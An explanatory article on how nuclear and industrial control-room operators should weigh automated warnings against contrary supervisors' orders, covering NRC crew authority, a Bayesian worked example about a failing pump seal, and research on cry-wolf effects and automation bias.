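# When automated warnings contradict supervisors' orders in control rooms

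## What does it mean for a warning to contradict the chain of command?

A warning contradicts the chain of command when an automated system points to one action and a person with authority over the operator orders another. The chain of command determines whose instructions an operator must follow. In the control rooms of reactors, pipelines, power grids and chemical plants, operators use instruments and screens to monitor equipment they mostly cannot see. Automated systems also warn them of danger or recommend a step, usually in agreement with their supervisors' orders.

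Suppose it is three in the morning and a reactor is running at full power. A diagnostic program has compared the pressures and temperatures around the shaft seal of a large coolant pump with records of past seal failures, and it displays a recommendation to lower power and stop the pump. If the seal fails, hot reactor water will leak into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. No reading has yet reached the limit at which the plant's written procedures require action. The shift manager, the senior manager on duty, tells the crew to hold full power until the engineers come in at seven, so the operator at the controls now has an order that contradicts the program's recommendation.

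### Who works on a reactor shift, and who may order what

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both reactors and the people who operate them. *Operators' Licenses*, a section of the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations) in force in July 2026, describes two grades of license. An operator may manipulate the controls, and a senior operator may also direct the licensed work of other operators. "Controls" here means only the apparatus that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity, roughly the tendency of the chain reaction to grow or die down.

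A 2013 chapter of the NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, which prepares the agency's inspectors for plant visits, describes a typical crew. Two unit operators work the main panels. One, the "operator at the controls", watches the instruments, makes routine adjustments and may not leave the area until another operator takes over. The other runs tests and handles whatever would distract the first. Non-licensed operators walk the plant and operate equipment outside the control room. The unit supervisor and the shift manager both hold senior licenses. The supervisor directs the unit operators and reports to the shift manager, who is responsible for the safe operation of the whole plant.

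The shift manager also has ordinary managerial powers, including training the crew, scheduling absences and administering discipline. The shift manager can therefore discipline an operator who refuses their order.

The shift technical advisor (STA) is somewhat outside the chain of command, advising the crew but commanding no one. The STA is an engineer with expertise in reactor physics and thermodynamics who gives the crew an independent assessment when conditions become abnormal. The industry added the post after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The STA need not hold an operating license, although many utilities put a senior operator in the role.

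The NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, in its 2009 text, required each plant owner to name senior operators to direct its licensed operators. A site executive without a senior operator license may outrank the shift manager in the company, but the rule does not let the executive direct the crew. Whenever the unit was running, one senior operator had to be in the control room, with a second licensed person at the controls. These minimum crews date back to a staffing rule that the NRC published in July 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. They may change, since the NRC (2026) proposed in July a sweeping revision of its reactor rules that extends to plant operation.

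Outside an emergency, the unit supervisor approves every deliberate change in reactivity. In an emergency, the plant may depart from the conditions of its license, and the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* identifies a licensed senior operator as the lowest-ranking person who may approve that. Unit operators have some freedom to act without approval, most importantly to shut the reactor down when its safety is in jeopardy. If safety were not in jeopardy, the operator in the pump example would be breaking a rule by lowering power against the shift manager's order.

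Plants that burn coal or gas have a similar structure. The Electric Power Research Institute's guideline *Conduct of Operations for Control Room Personnel* (2013) defines the control room supervisor as the person responsible for the unit and for directing everyone on shift.

### What automated systems give the operator

A reactor control room has hundreds of alarm tiles, called annunciators. When a measured quantity crosses a set limit, a horn sounds and the tile flashes. Each tile has a written response procedure that lists the limit, the possible causes and the actions to take. The NRC manual gives steps for handling an unexpected alarm. The unit operator silences the horn, reports the alarm to the unit supervisor, takes any immediate action it requires, checks whether other alarms came in at the same moment, and acknowledges it. Then the crew works through the procedure, which includes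 checking other instruments to see whether the alarm is valid. The crew should carry out the procedure's actions even if the alarm has since cleared.

Status displays show temperatures, trends or a summary of the plant's safety functions, but leave the reader to decide how to respond.

Diagnostic advice identifies a probable fault, and procedural advice recommends a next step. The program in the pump example gives both. Reactor crews have for years used similar risk software, which recalculates the likelihood of core damage as equipment goes out of service. Plants sort the results into colors. At green, the crew needs only its normal maintenance controls. At yellow or orange, it adds precautions. The crew never enters red deliberately, and if the plant is in red, the crew immediately starts working to get out of it.

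When a limit is crossed, the automatic protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling without needing anyone's approval.

The dilemma arises only when a system suggests an action and leaves a person to decide whether to take it. Automatic protection acts without leaving the operator anything to decide. A supervisor could order the crew to disable it beforehand, but the operator would then be weighing the order against the plant's rules rather than against a recommendation. With a status display, the operator and the supervisor may disagree about what the readings mean, but the display doesn't recommend an action that could conflict with the supervisor's order.

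Alarms are a mixed case. They are technically advisory, because they leave the action to a person, but plant management has approved the written response procedure in advance. An operator who follows that procedure is obeying the organization, and can cite the document if a supervisor departs from standing instructions by saying to ignore the alarm.

The pump recommendation has no such backing, because no procedural limit has been reached. The NRC manual describes a slower process for such degraded conditions. A team from operations and engineering evaluates the risk, sets interim limits below the procedural one, and decides what the crew will do at each. Management then approves the plan. At three in the morning this plan does not exist yet, so the crew's only reason to follow the program's recommendation over the shift manager's order is that they find it credible.

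The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer US framework for commercial reactors, illustrates the difference between advising and acting. It covers plants that vary their output to follow demand from the grid. Such a plant must have an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed human operator that can immediately refuse a demand when meeting it could challenge safe operation. The rule does not list software that only recommends refusing. Such software could help only if a person acted on its recommendation, and that person may have a supervisor who wants the plant to meet the demand.

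### Four cases

The pump warning is right if the danger it reports is present. Whether the order to hold full power until seven is sensible, all things considered, is a separate question, because a danger can be real while the recommended remedy is worse than waiting.

| | The order is right | The order is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is right** | The seal is wearing out slowly. The plant's other coolant pump has an electrical fault that technicians will clear by six, and losing both pumps at power is the greater hazard. | The seal is failing fast. Holding full power ends in a leak. |
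| **The warning is wrong** | A sensor has drifted and the seal is sound. Stopping the pump would disturb a healthy plant and lose output for nothing. | The seal is sound, but a failing power supply is corrupting its readings and others that the crew relies on. Carrying on as normal is unsafe. So is stopping the pump, which would change reactor power while the instruments are unreliable. |

An operator who always followed the automated warnings would do well only where the seal is failing fast. One who always obeyed the supervisor would be right in both cases in the left-hand column, but would fail to act during the leak and the instrument failure. The cases differ in how common and how harmful they are, so this count doesn't show that obeying the supervisor is better. How common each case is depends partly on the probability that a given warning is true, which can be low even for a good detector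 if the danger is rare. One serious leak may do more harm than many needless power reductions, though a needless reduction is also a disturbance and carries some risk.

A blunt precedence rule, which fixes in advance whether the warning or the order prevails, still has some merit. Crews under time pressure cannot debate every conflict, and each member needs to be able to predict what the others will do. The rule makes this possible, though it will sometimes be wrong. That may be acceptable for a particular warning whose errors are well understood, but such a rule is much harder to defend for every warning and every order a plant can produce.

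Operators who have time can also compare the suspect reading with other instruments, ask the supervisor to come and look, or ask what reading would justify stopping. The NRC manual tells workers who do not understand something to stop the task until they do. That works well for a job such as opening a valve, but it helps less at a reactor already at full power, where doing nothing means continuing to run it, as the shift manager ordered.

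### Three conflicts that look alike

An operator told to "hold full power" can't tell from the order alone what the shift manager knows or believes. At least three different situations could have led to the order, and they call for different remedies.

The shift manager may not have seen the warning. To guard against this, the alarm drill requires the operator to report each unexpected alarm to the unit supervisor, who can tell the shift manager. This protection is weaker when it is most needed, during a reactor trip or similar upset. So many alarms may arrive then that, according to the NRC manual, crews suspend the formal drill and operators judge for themselves which alarms to pass on. The manual provides other channels, including crew updates, which are short announcements any member may make, and briefings at which the supervisor asks each person for input. If the shift manager changes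 the order after hearing about the pump program's warning, the crew had a communication problem rather than a dispute over authority.

The shift manager may instead have seen the recommendation and judged it false. This is a dispute about a fact, and the supervisor may well have better information, for example that technicians replaced the sensor yesterday and it has read high ever since. Plants expect supervisors to make such judgments. When an alarm keeps repeating, the unit supervisor may classify it as a nuisance, after which operators no longer have to report it or consult its procedure. The manual cautions that people naturally assume the next horn is the nuisance alarm again, so they may miss a new alarm that arrives with it. The supervisor's rank has no bearing on whether the seal is leaking, but evidence such as a second instrument or the program's record of past false alarms can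 settle the dispute.

In the remaining situation, the shift manager believes the warning but wants the electricity anyway. Utilities typically run their reactors at 100 percent of licensed power, so any precautionary reduction lowers output. Weighing output is not in itself misconduct. EPRI describes the ideal plant organization as one that seeks "maximum long-term production" while properly balancing safety, cost and environmental compliance, and someone on shift has to do that balancing. The operator and the manager already agree about the seal, so better sensors will not resolve their conflict. The operator needs the power to refuse, or someone outside the chain of command to appeal to.

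It is easy to mistake a safety judgment for a production judgment. A shift manager who keeps a pump running despite a warning, because the other pump is unreliable, has accepted the warning but judged that stopping would be more dangerous. Mistaking a production judgment for a safety judgment is arguably more common, since a supervisor who wants to keep running has a motive to doubt the sensor and may not be aware of it. One practical test is to ask what reading would change the order, since a supervisor who disbelieves the warning should be able to name one.

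### What counts as evidence

A direct test of how people handle these conflicts would need an automated recommendation, a contrary order from someone with authority over the operator, an operator who knew of both, and a record of what the operator did. Judging whether the operator chose well also requires knowing whether the danger was real. Few studies seem to have all of this. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of checking for oneself, usually have participants work with a machine but no supervisor. Research on speaking up includes a supervisor, but the subordinate's doubts generally come from their own observation or from a colleague. Each kind of research can help explain half of the problem, but combining them requires assuming that people weigh an automated recommendation against a supervisor's order much as they weigh each alone.

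Manuals and regulations show what organizations expect of a crew, which is not always what crews do. The NRC manual describes its programs as typical and refers inspectors to each plant's own procedures.

Accident investigations come closest to showing how these conflicts happen in practice, because they sometimes record the warning, the order and the response together. But they are a skewed sample, since investigators study cases where something went wrong. If the shift manager holds full power until seven and the engineers find that a bad sensor caused the warning, no one convenes an inquiry. The accident record will therefore tend to make supervisors who said "continue" look wrong more often than they were.

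## When should an operator believe the warning over the order?

The operator in the pump example should act on the program's warning if a real seal failure is likely enough to justify stopping. The rough calculation below uses illustrative numbers, not data from any plant.

### How often a warning is true

The chance that a warning is true depends on three rates. The base rate is how often the danger is present. The detection rate is the share of real dangers that set off a warning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set one off. Suppose the seal is failing in 1 of every 1,000 cases the program examines, and the program gives a warning for 95% of failing seals and 1% of sound ones.

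In 100,000 cases, 100 seals are failing and the program warns about 95 of them. The other 99,900 are sound and the program warns about 999 of those. That makes 1,094 warnings, of which 95 are true, so the chance that any one warning is true is about 8.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

chance of danger given a warning = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

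The program detects 95% of failing seals, but the chance that a warning is true is much lower because sound seals vastly outnumber failing ones. Even a small error rate among the sound seals produces ten times as many warnings as the real failures do. With older seals, of which 1 in 100 was failing, about half of the same program's warnings would be true.

Researchers call this chance the positive predictive value of a warning. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Many real detectors are also less accurate than the imaginary pump program. Modern explosives detectors for cabin baggage catch 75 to 90% of bombs, with false-alarm rates of 6 to 20%, according to *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues,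 2025). If 1 in 1,000 bags contained a bomb, only 1.5% of warnings would be true even at the best of those rates.

Air traffic control has some of the best field data because its computers log the alerts that warn controllers when two aircraft may come too close. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, experts reviewed 315 of these alerts, recorded over 11 months in one area of West African airspace, and judged 313 false.

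### What stopping costs

If stopping the pump causes a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 100 units when the seal is failing, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of failure is above 1%. At 8.7%, the crew accepts a loss of 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of 8.7.

A crew that stopped at every one of the 1,094 warnings would lose 1,094 units by stopping and avoid losses of 9,500. With these losses, ignoring the warnings would be a mistake, even though 999 of them, about ten in eleven, would be false alarms. Most justified stops will follow false alarms, so a needless stop is not in itself a sign that the operator judged badly.

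### What the operator can learn from the order

The shift manager's order to hold full power is also evidence about the seal. Suppose the manager has seen the warning and knows something independent of it, such as the result of a recent inspection. Suppose managers with such knowledge are five times as likely to give this order when the seal is sound as when it is failing. Before the order, the odds were 95 true warnings to 999 false ones. The order multiplies the false side by five, so the odds become 95 to 4,995, and the chance that the seal is failing is about 1.9%.

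Stopping is still the better choice, but only barely. To bring the chance of a faulty seal below 1%, the order would have to be more than 9.4 times as likely with a sound seal as with a faulty one. An order from a supervisor with good enough information can therefore outweigh the warning, and an operator who dismissed every such order as interference would be ignoring evidence.

But the factor of five depends on the manager having that information. A manager who has not seen the warning would probably give the usual order for full power whether or not the seal was failing. The operator then learns almost nothing about the seal from the order, and the chance that it is failing stays close to 8.7%. The same is true if the manager believes the warning but wants the electricity.

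A manager may also doubt the warning only because the program is usually wrong. The operator's 8.7% estimate already accounts for the program's false alarms, so lowering it for this reason would count them twice. To find out whether this is the manager's only reason, the operator can ask what the manager is relying on besides the program's record.

### The personal cost of defying an order

So far we have counted only the plant's losses. Suppose that an operator who stops the pump against orders also loses 5 units, through discipline or lost standing, if the warning proves false. If *p* is the chance that the seal is failing, the expected loss is 100*p* from obeying and 1 + 5(1 − *p*) from stopping. Stopping is therefore better for the operator only when *p* is above 6/105, or about 5.7%.

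After the informed order, the chance of failure is still 1.9% and stopping is still better for the plant, but an operator who would have stopped without the penalty now obeys. Any penalty above about 0.9 would have the same effect as the penalty of 5, and 0.9 is less than the cost of the stop itself.

The plant could remove the penalty or improve the program. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1% while detection stayed at 95%, the chance of failure after the informed order would be about 16%, and the operator would stop despite the penalty. Raising the program's warning threshold might not achieve this, because the program would usually miss more real failures too.

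| Situation | Chance the seal is failing | Chance at which stopping pays for the operator | Operator's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed order, no penalty | 8.7% | 1% | Stop |
| Uninformed order, penalty of 5 | 8.7% | 5.7% | Stop |
| Informed order, no penalty | 1.9% | 1% | Stop |
| Informed order, penalty of 5 | 1.9% | 5.7% | Obey |
| Informed order, penalty of 5, false alarms cut to 0.1% | 16% | 5.7% | Stop |

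All of this assumes that the operator gives the plant's losses their full weight. An operator who felt only a tenth of those losses, but the whole penalty, would need a 34% chance of failure to justify stopping, which even the improved program would not provide. An operator who expected to be blamed for a leak or hurt by one would need a lower chance.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats the manager's information as independent of the program's, but often it won't be. If the manager checks a gauge that reads from the same faulty sensor, or from another sensor on the same failing power supply, the gauge and the program will agree for reasons unrelated to the seal. A reassuring reading may be worthless for the same reason.

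Stopping may also be dangerous. If it carried a 1 in 50 chance of an accident costing 100 units, the average cost of a stop would rise from 1 unit to 3. The crew would then need a 3% chance of seal failure to justify stopping, and the manager who ordered full power would be right.

The crew could also check another instrument first. Suppose this would settle the question but add a loss of 0.1. After the informed order, checking and then stopping only if the seal is failing has an expected loss of about 0.12, compared with 1 for stopping at once and 1.9 for carrying on. Checking is by far the best choice if there is time for it. But if half of all failing seals would give way before the check was finished, its expected loss would rise to about 1.04, slightly worse than stopping at once.

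Whether the crew can reverse an action also matters. Crews can usually restart a healthy pump, but they cannot undo a leak, so stopping the pump leaves them free to change their minds. When a protective action would damage the equipment it protects, as some do, there is a stronger case for waiting.

### The cry-wolf effect

On these figures, a crew should act on a warning even when more than 90% of such warnings are false. But after repeated false alarms, people often respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Most experiments on this effect have tested students working without a supervisor.

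The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the first book on the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one of his experiments, participants received three successive warnings of an electric shock over three minutes and could act to protect themselves at any point before it was due. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. If control room operators behave similarly, a warning's credibility when it first appears may matter more than anything the crew learns over the next few minutes.

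Later experiments measured how often people respond to alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students dealt with alarms while doing other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so someone whose alarms were true half the time answered about half of them. About 10% answered all or none. *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (Bliss, 1993), the dissertation behind the paper, reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task made a modest difference.

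Matching is a poor strategy when a missed danger could do serious damage. A pump operator who responded to 8.7% of the program's warnings, with no way of telling which were true, would on average stop for about 8 of the 95 failing seals and keep running with the other 87.

Four experiments by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, show what makes the effect stronger or weaker. Their 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged faulty containers of product. The experimenters varied how common faults were, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people who received true alarms half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

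Participants got the best score by ignoring alarms that were mostly false, because they lost as many points for a missed fault as for a false alarm. Manzey and colleagues note that this strategy fails when a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm, as it does in a power plant.

In the second experiment, participants could check each alarm against accurate data, which took them away from their other work for about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect nearly vanished. Even people whose alarms were false nine times in ten checked most of them, and still did in the third experiment, when a check took about 14 seconds. In the fourth, the experimenters added another task instead. Three of the 12 people with the least reliable alarms then ignored more than 90% of them. This is a mixed result for control rooms, because crews are busiest during the upsets in which alarms matter most.

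Being able to check alerts may explain why air traffic controllers seem to cope with so many false ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities. They classed 47% as false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They watch the same aircraft on their own screens, so the alert is seldom their only source of information. The pump operator has less information to check a warning against if the program has detected a pattern that no single gauge shows.

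The size of the effect also depends on the stakes and on timing. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads and faced a large penalty for leaving icy roads untreated. False alarms reduced their compliance only moderately. Participants were more likely to follow advice that included a probability, according to the press release in InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). The pump program could be changed simply to display an 8.7% chance of seal failure beside its recommendation.

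An early false alarm may be especially harmful. In the driving study *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, drivers whose first alert about an approaching emergency vehicle was false took 8.45 seconds to respond to the next, true one, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. The first group's response time fell to 3.95 seconds at the second true alert, so the loss of trust was partly reversible.

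### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

False alarms could also change what operators do when no alarm is sounding. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, acting as though there is danger when an alarm sounds, from reliance, acting as though there is none when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers only reliance. Operators have good grounds to rely on the pump program, because it stays silent in 98,906 of the 100,000 cases and is wrong in 5 of those, or about one in 20,000.

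Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people's compliance with alerts is independent of their reliance on them. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had a spoken alert that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. These students took 1.69 seconds to respond to failures, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alert and 0.91 seconds for students with no alert.

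The students whose alert gave false alarms also tracked worse than the perfect-alert group when the alert was silent. They apparently kept glancing at the gauge, even though the alert never missed a failure and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. Another group had an alert that missed 32 of the 40 failures but never sounded falsely. These students relied less on silence but responded to alerts just as fast. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and come to distrust the whole system. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect in their own experiments, so the question remains open. In a control room, some extra watching during quiet periods may be fine, provided it does not draw attention from something more urgent.

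Manzey and colleagues recommend "clear and binding orders" to respond to every alarm when operators cannot check the alarms and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm, citing cockpit collision warnings as an example. Huegli and colleagues found that professional baggage screeners missed more knives when the detector highlighted the wrong part of the bag. They similarly suggest automating the decision or giving screeners clear instructions.

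Such a rule would also protect the operator from the personal penalty, because stopping the pump under a standing instruction would no longer mean defying anyone. The case for the rule is weaker when a crew has other instruments and time to read them, as the pump crew may have before seven o'clock.

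## Do people trust automated advice too much or too little?

In the cry-wolf experiments, people ignored alarms that were usually false. When an aid is usually right, people often show automation bias instead and don't read the gauges beside it, so those gauges can't protect the crew.

Psychologists sort the resulting errors by what the aid did. In an omission error, the aid fails to report a problem and the person misses it too. The pump operator would make one if the program did not report a failing seal and the operator overlooked the seal's rising temperature on an ordinary gauge. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The operator would make one by stopping a healthy pump on the program's recommendation, with normal readings in plain view.

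### An aid that was right 94% of the time

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran many of the early experiments in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes one in which 80 undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever one of four gauges entered its red zone, and other buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 such events in all.

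Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others, so it was 94% reliable on each count. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail. They also said that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a student who checked them would always have known when to ignore the aid.

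Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six.

| | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
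| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

On balance the aid helped. Because of it, students got about 11 events right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and about 6 wrong that they would otherwise have got right. But that counts every event equally. If mistakes on the 12 faulty events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as mistakes on the others, students would have been better off without the aid. In a real plant they might well do more harm. Skitka points out that designers cannot program an aid for every contingency, and the crew may also have no procedure for a fault that nobody foresaw.

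The students underestimated the aid but still relied on it. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Asking operators whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they use it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

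### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

Professionals make errors similar to those of undergraduates earning course credit, who have little reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the experimenters planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

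About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians whose advice had no planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice had some. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on each of those cases by around 28 points.

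Misleading advice may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, because a physician who spotted a planted error and ignored it would still have lacked the good advice that the other group received. Separating the two effects would take a third group working without AI, which the trial did not have. The model's age matters less. GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026, but the experimenters planted the errors themselves, so the result depends little on how often the model makes mistakes on its own.

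### Failing to look, or looking and disbelieving

A student who follows an aid's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and believed the aid instead. The difference matters for the pump operator, who can hardly overlook a shift manager's order. If people make commission errors because they don't look at conflicting evidence, they may be less likely to make them once somebody has pointed it out.

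Skitka tested the two explanations with written scenarios that gave people information from both sources. In one, 70 students imagined hearing a loud bang while flying an aircraft. The flight computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. The experimenters told the students how often each source was right and asked which engine they would shut down. Most students followed the more reliable source. When the sources were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

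The reactor version is closer to the pump case. Sixty-one students imagined being the shift supervisor at a nuclear plant. For half of them, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the temperature and coolant gauges looked normal. For the rest, the gauges indicated overheating and the computer found nothing wrong. A shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of residents for hours. The students again had no general preference for the computer, but they preferred to shut the reactor down. They did so in a little over two-thirds of their choices, whether the computer or the gauges pointed to a shutdown. The preference was stronger when failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

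Skitka concludes that the simulator students mostly failed to look, rather than looking and discounting what they saw. The scenarios may make people's judgment seem better than it is, though, because they involve no time pressure and supply exact percentages, while few operators know that a gauge is right, say, 80% of the time.

If Skitka is right, ordinary automation bias is a poor predictor of what operators do when a supervisor contradicts a warning, because the order presents them with the opposing view. The preference for action would favor the warning, since the pump program recommends doing something and the shift manager wants to carry on as before. But the students imagined themselves in charge, with no orders to keep the reactor running, and they faced no consequences for a needless shutdown.

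### Adding a second person

Two people watching the same instruments ought to catch more problems than one person. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same simulator, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other, as co-pilot, helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work.

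Across the whole experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 unannounced events and followed 3.25 wrong instructions, and working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. If a lone student misses 31% of the six unannounced events, two students watching independently would both miss only about 10%, or roughly 0.6 events. The second student evidently did not provide an independent check. Skitka cites research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, as a reason to expect this. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the students. Reactor crews limit this kind of distraction by dividing the work.

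NASA ran a parallel study with pairs of professional pilots, who made these errors too. The study included no pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether having a partner reduced the errors.

The student experiment also compared three ways of teaching people to use the aid. The experimenters told the first group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the second group that they must. They told the third group to check and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first group and 3.31 for the second. The difference between the first two groups was not significant. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference.

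None of the training reduced omission errors, possibly because a wrong instruction can remind people of their training, but when the aid misses something, they get no reminder and have to watch the gauges constantly. Training had a limited benefit for commission errors, and the best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The physicians in Pakistan had far more training, but we can't tell how much it helped them because there was no untrained group for comparison.

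### Making people accountable

In another student experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick led some participants to expect that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation errors. Because the experimenters decided who would be held accountable in this way, the design supports the conclusion that accountability caused the improvement, at least among students who otherwise had little at stake.

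The result held only partly for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style accountability with pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Assigning accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors.

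The experimenters' instructions may have had no effect because pilots already expect to answer for a flight. The finding about felt accountability is harder to interpret because the researchers looked for it after the experiment and did not control which pilots felt accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, in which case trying to make other pilots feel accountable might not make them check more.

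Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected signs of a problem when those signs had not appeared. An operator who later says that the gauges confirmed the warning may be sincere but wrong. This is a reason to be careful with accident reports that rely on crews' memories.

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on accountability for checking AI output, with 1,370 participants in total. In the first, participants played marketing staff approving AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Some were told to check everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. Others were told that they needed to do only a basic check before sending the posts straight to the client. Two of the four posts contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock.

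Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as intentionally neglecting to check. More complacent participants were more likely to accept the incorrect posts. Each extra point of complacency was associated with 75% higher odds of approving the incorrect post about opening hours. The same pattern appeared among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback.

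This evidence is weaker than it looks, because felt accountability had no significant direct link with accepting wrong output, only an indirect one through complacency. Le and Kunz also based these analyses on how accountable participants said they felt, not on which instructions they had received, so the result is more like the correlation among the pilots than the effect in the student experiment.

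The later experiments suggest where checking is likely to lapse. The link between weak accountability and complacency was strongest when a task was complex and participants also had several other urgent jobs. Complacency reduced people's willingness to oversee the AI when their work depended on teammates, but not when they worked independently. More complacent participants were also more likely to accept wrong output when they expected to be evaluated on how well they had followed procedure, but not when they expected to answer for results. These experiments used imagined office work, such as refunds and warranty claims, but a reactor crew in an upset is also busy, interdependent and bound by procedure, so the same conditions would be worth testing there.

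In these experiments, people were accountable for checking or for being right. The pump operator also answers to the shift manager, who has already given the order. This might make the operator check more carefully or simply obey.

### When people turn away from good advice

Other researchers have found too little trust. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human. Those who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless somebody explained why it might err. However, the explanation also increased reliance on aids that did not warrant it.

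Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several studies as evidence that people may judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. They suggest that accountability could make this problem worse, because people who must justify a decision examine their adviser more critically, and a high but imperfect accuracy rate may draw their attention to the adviser's errors. On this view, accountability could correct overtrust in one setting but lead to undertrust in another.

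People may react less strongly to errors if they are told in advance to expect them. In the experiment behind *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorting images with an AI's help knew from the start that it was accurate 85% of the time. This was meant to keep a single mistake from destroying their trust. A plant could likewise tell crews in advance how often the pump program's warnings will be false.

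People also seem to respond to advice differently when they already have an answer of their own. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that lay people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and among people with relevant expertise. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. Those who began far from the recommendation generally ended almost as far from it. Skitka's simulator students, by contrast, were busy with the joystick and usually received the aid's instructions before they had formed a view.

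The aid's track record may explain another apparent conflict between studies. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant study checked most alarms when they could, even when nine in ten were false, while Skitka's students often acted without checking. But Skitka's aid was nearly always right, so a check would usually have confirmed its advice. If so, a crew might make both errors with the same pump program, doubting its warnings but no longer watching the seal when there are none. Either error could lead the crew to miss a rare but damaging failure.

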